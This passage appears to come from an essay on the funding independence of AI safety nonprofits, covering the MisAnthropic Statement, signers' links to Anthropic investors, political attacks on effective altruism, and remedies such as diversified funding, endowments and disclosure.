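The best test so far came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers also object that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

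Several people who signed it lead organisations with money from Anthropic's investors.

| Signer or organiser | Link to an Anthropic investor |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $1.1M in one round, and its political arm $1.6M |
| Geoffrey Irving, co-founder of Resolution | Coefficient is Resolution's only funder so far |
| Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute | Tallinn co-founded the institute |

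Irving's signature is the most striking, because Resolution has no other funder. But he had more protection than most grantees, because most of Resolution's grant is guaranteed and the conditions on the rest don't concern what he says about Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety had less to lose from offending Coefficient, since Todd reported in early 2025 that it was no longer getting Good Ventures' money.

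These cases show that grantees with secure funding can attack a company their donors have invested in. They reveal little about people who wanted to sign but kept quiet. A researcher whose grant ends in three months has more reason to worry about offending a funder than Irving does. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It will take at least another round of grants to see whether any of them lost funding for signing.

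### Political attacks on funded institutions

*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some groups promoting AI safety were serving their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes. Sacks's best-known complaint that month was about Anthropic, a company rather than a nonprofit. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes him accusing it of trying to bring in "Woke AI" and regulation through Democratic states.

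The attacks on nonprofits became more specific in April 2026. The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, reported that staff of the Center for AI Safety had founded Humans First, a group aimed at conservatives. Sacks shared the story and called Humans First "a censorship power play" in a post that got more than 21 million views.

By September the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism as a whole. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". A White House memo called the movement globalist and sectarian, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026). *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) reported critics' claims of a coordinated campaign linked to Moskovitz, whom it calls a Democratic megadonor.

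The Stanford Review published the most detailed accusation in October, claiming that effective altruists had used the OpenAI breach to build support for a slowdown they had planned in advance. The article is a newspaper investigation, not an official inquiry, and quotes no reply from the groups it names. The table separates what The Dossier and the Stanford Review documented from what they inferred.

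| Subject | On record | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Humans First | Its founders worked at the Center for AI Safety, which has received over $12M from Coefficient | Donors used it to infiltrate the right |
| Letter from 1,300 AI company employees asking for a slowdown | Two nonprofits, Guidelight and Encode, helped organise it, and Tallinn's fund supports Encode | The donors' network planned it |
| Redwood and METR's report on the breach | Coefficient funds Redwood, and the writers have worked at effective altruist groups | The report was a step in a campaign |
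| Coxon's resignation | *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview 18 minutes before he announced it, and Encode's lawyer quickly shared the announcement | The network staged it |

The grants and job histories mostly come from public records, but the evidence of a plan is much weaker. An interview that appears 18 minutes early shows that Coxon had spoken to a journalist beforehand, as people who want publicity usually do, but not that a donor arranged his resignation. The Stanford Review also treats old friendships, former partners and accounts on an effective altruism forum as evidence, although people in a small field will have many such ties even if they are not plotting anything.

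Some of its details suggest the opposite. One of the two bills it presents as a response to the breach was an amended version of an existing bill, so its sponsor must have been working on the subject already. It also says Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but the MisAnthropic Statement names Tegmark as chair. The Dossier's $12 million is a total for the Center for AI Safety and does not show that Coefficient paid for Humans First.

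Rao (2026) makes a better criticism in *EA Safety*. He argues that effective altruism has become part of a larger network that includes donors, research institutes and parts of the AI industry. He has friends in it and doesn't think its aims are malign, but he objects that its members are good at putting numbers on their uncertainty and rarely doubt the assumptions behind the numbers. If he is right, people at ten institutes could make the same mistake without ever discussing it. That is a good reason to want other centres of power, even if every accusation of plotting is false.

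The movement also has critics on the left. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the movement's ideas give very rich people a moral excuse to seek more wealth and power, but grants that its more humble followers often fund worthy projects.

### How the organisations answered

The groups that spoke to Zeff in 2025 called the accusations an attempt to intimidate critics. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, responded more mildly a year later. He told AFP that the movement's ideas are strange enough that people can sincerely misunderstand them, and that the movement should explain them better (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). The movement has no leader or official spokesperson, so nobody can answer for all the groups.

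In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, defends the movement's record on poverty by citing GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. The estimate answers the charge that effective altruists do not care about people, but not the charge that a few donors have too much influence over AI policy. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that other critics of the administration told Fortune the attacks distract from the public's growing concern about AI.

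Losing tax-exempt status would be a more serious threat, since donors could no longer deduct their gifts. In September 2026, members of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) wrote to the Treasury about reports that officials were preparing to act against left-leaning nonprofits before the midterm elections. The organisations they named, such as the Open Society Foundations, do not work mainly on AI safety. The senators pointed out that a senior official who asks for an audit of a particular taxpayer can go to prison for up to five years.

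Foreign money is another weak point. According to Mondaq, a House committee held a hearing in February 2026 on foreign donors' influence through American nonprofits, and discussed fiscal sponsors and donor-advised funds as ways to hide where money comes from. AI safety groups use both, and some of their donors are European.

A think tank that wants to advise Republicans now has a reason to avoid Coefficient's money, even without an official investigation. An official who has read the White House memo could refuse to meet Coefficient's grantees, though Coefficient may attach no political conditions to its grants.

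### Ways to stay independent

The simplest protection is to have several funders. If an institute with reserves for R months of spending loses a funder who pays a share f of its budget, it can carry on unchanged for R ÷ f months. With 12 months of reserves, it would last 15 months after losing a funder who paid 80%, and 24 months after losing one who paid half.

Coefficient has asked for more independent donors. It estimates that the AI safety grants it recommends to outside donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' own marginal grants. FAR.AI, for example, has announced many funders but still gets nearly all of its money from Coefficient. Having several funders also protects an institute less if they follow the same advisers. A new donor who is too busy to choose grants will probably give the money to an existing fund, which may support the same institutes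 for the same reasons.

An endowment gives an institution more freedom. The Future of Life Institute received $665 million in cryptocurrency from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and reportedly still has several hundred million dollars, so it can offend almost anyone without risking its payroll. But an institute that spends 5% of its endowment each year needs $8.3 million in endowment for every technical researcher, or about $250 million for a team of 30, which is more than Resolution's whole grant. Most of that money would also still be unspent if advanced AI arrived within a few years. The Future of Life Institute reportedly paid out only about $30 million in 2025, and some people in the field think that is too slow.

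Disclosure is much less burdensome. It lets readers judge a report with its funding in mind, as METR's statements about its ties to AI companies do, but it does not remove the ties. It also helps hostile readers, so an institute that names its funders may look more compromised than one that keeps them secret. The Stanford Review used Encode's published list of supporters to connect Encode to Tallinn, whereas Lorenz and Johnston had to trace fake accounts back to a group that does not have to name its donors.

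METR goes further by banning donations from the companies' employees, and it cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation either. METR has still raised plenty of money, but few evaluators are as well known, and a new one with the same rules might struggle to hire anyone. The rules will also exclude more funding as AI employees and the OpenAI Foundation come to hold a larger part of the money available. Even a strict ban on employees' donations would not by itself keep out money that outside investors had made from shares in the same companies.
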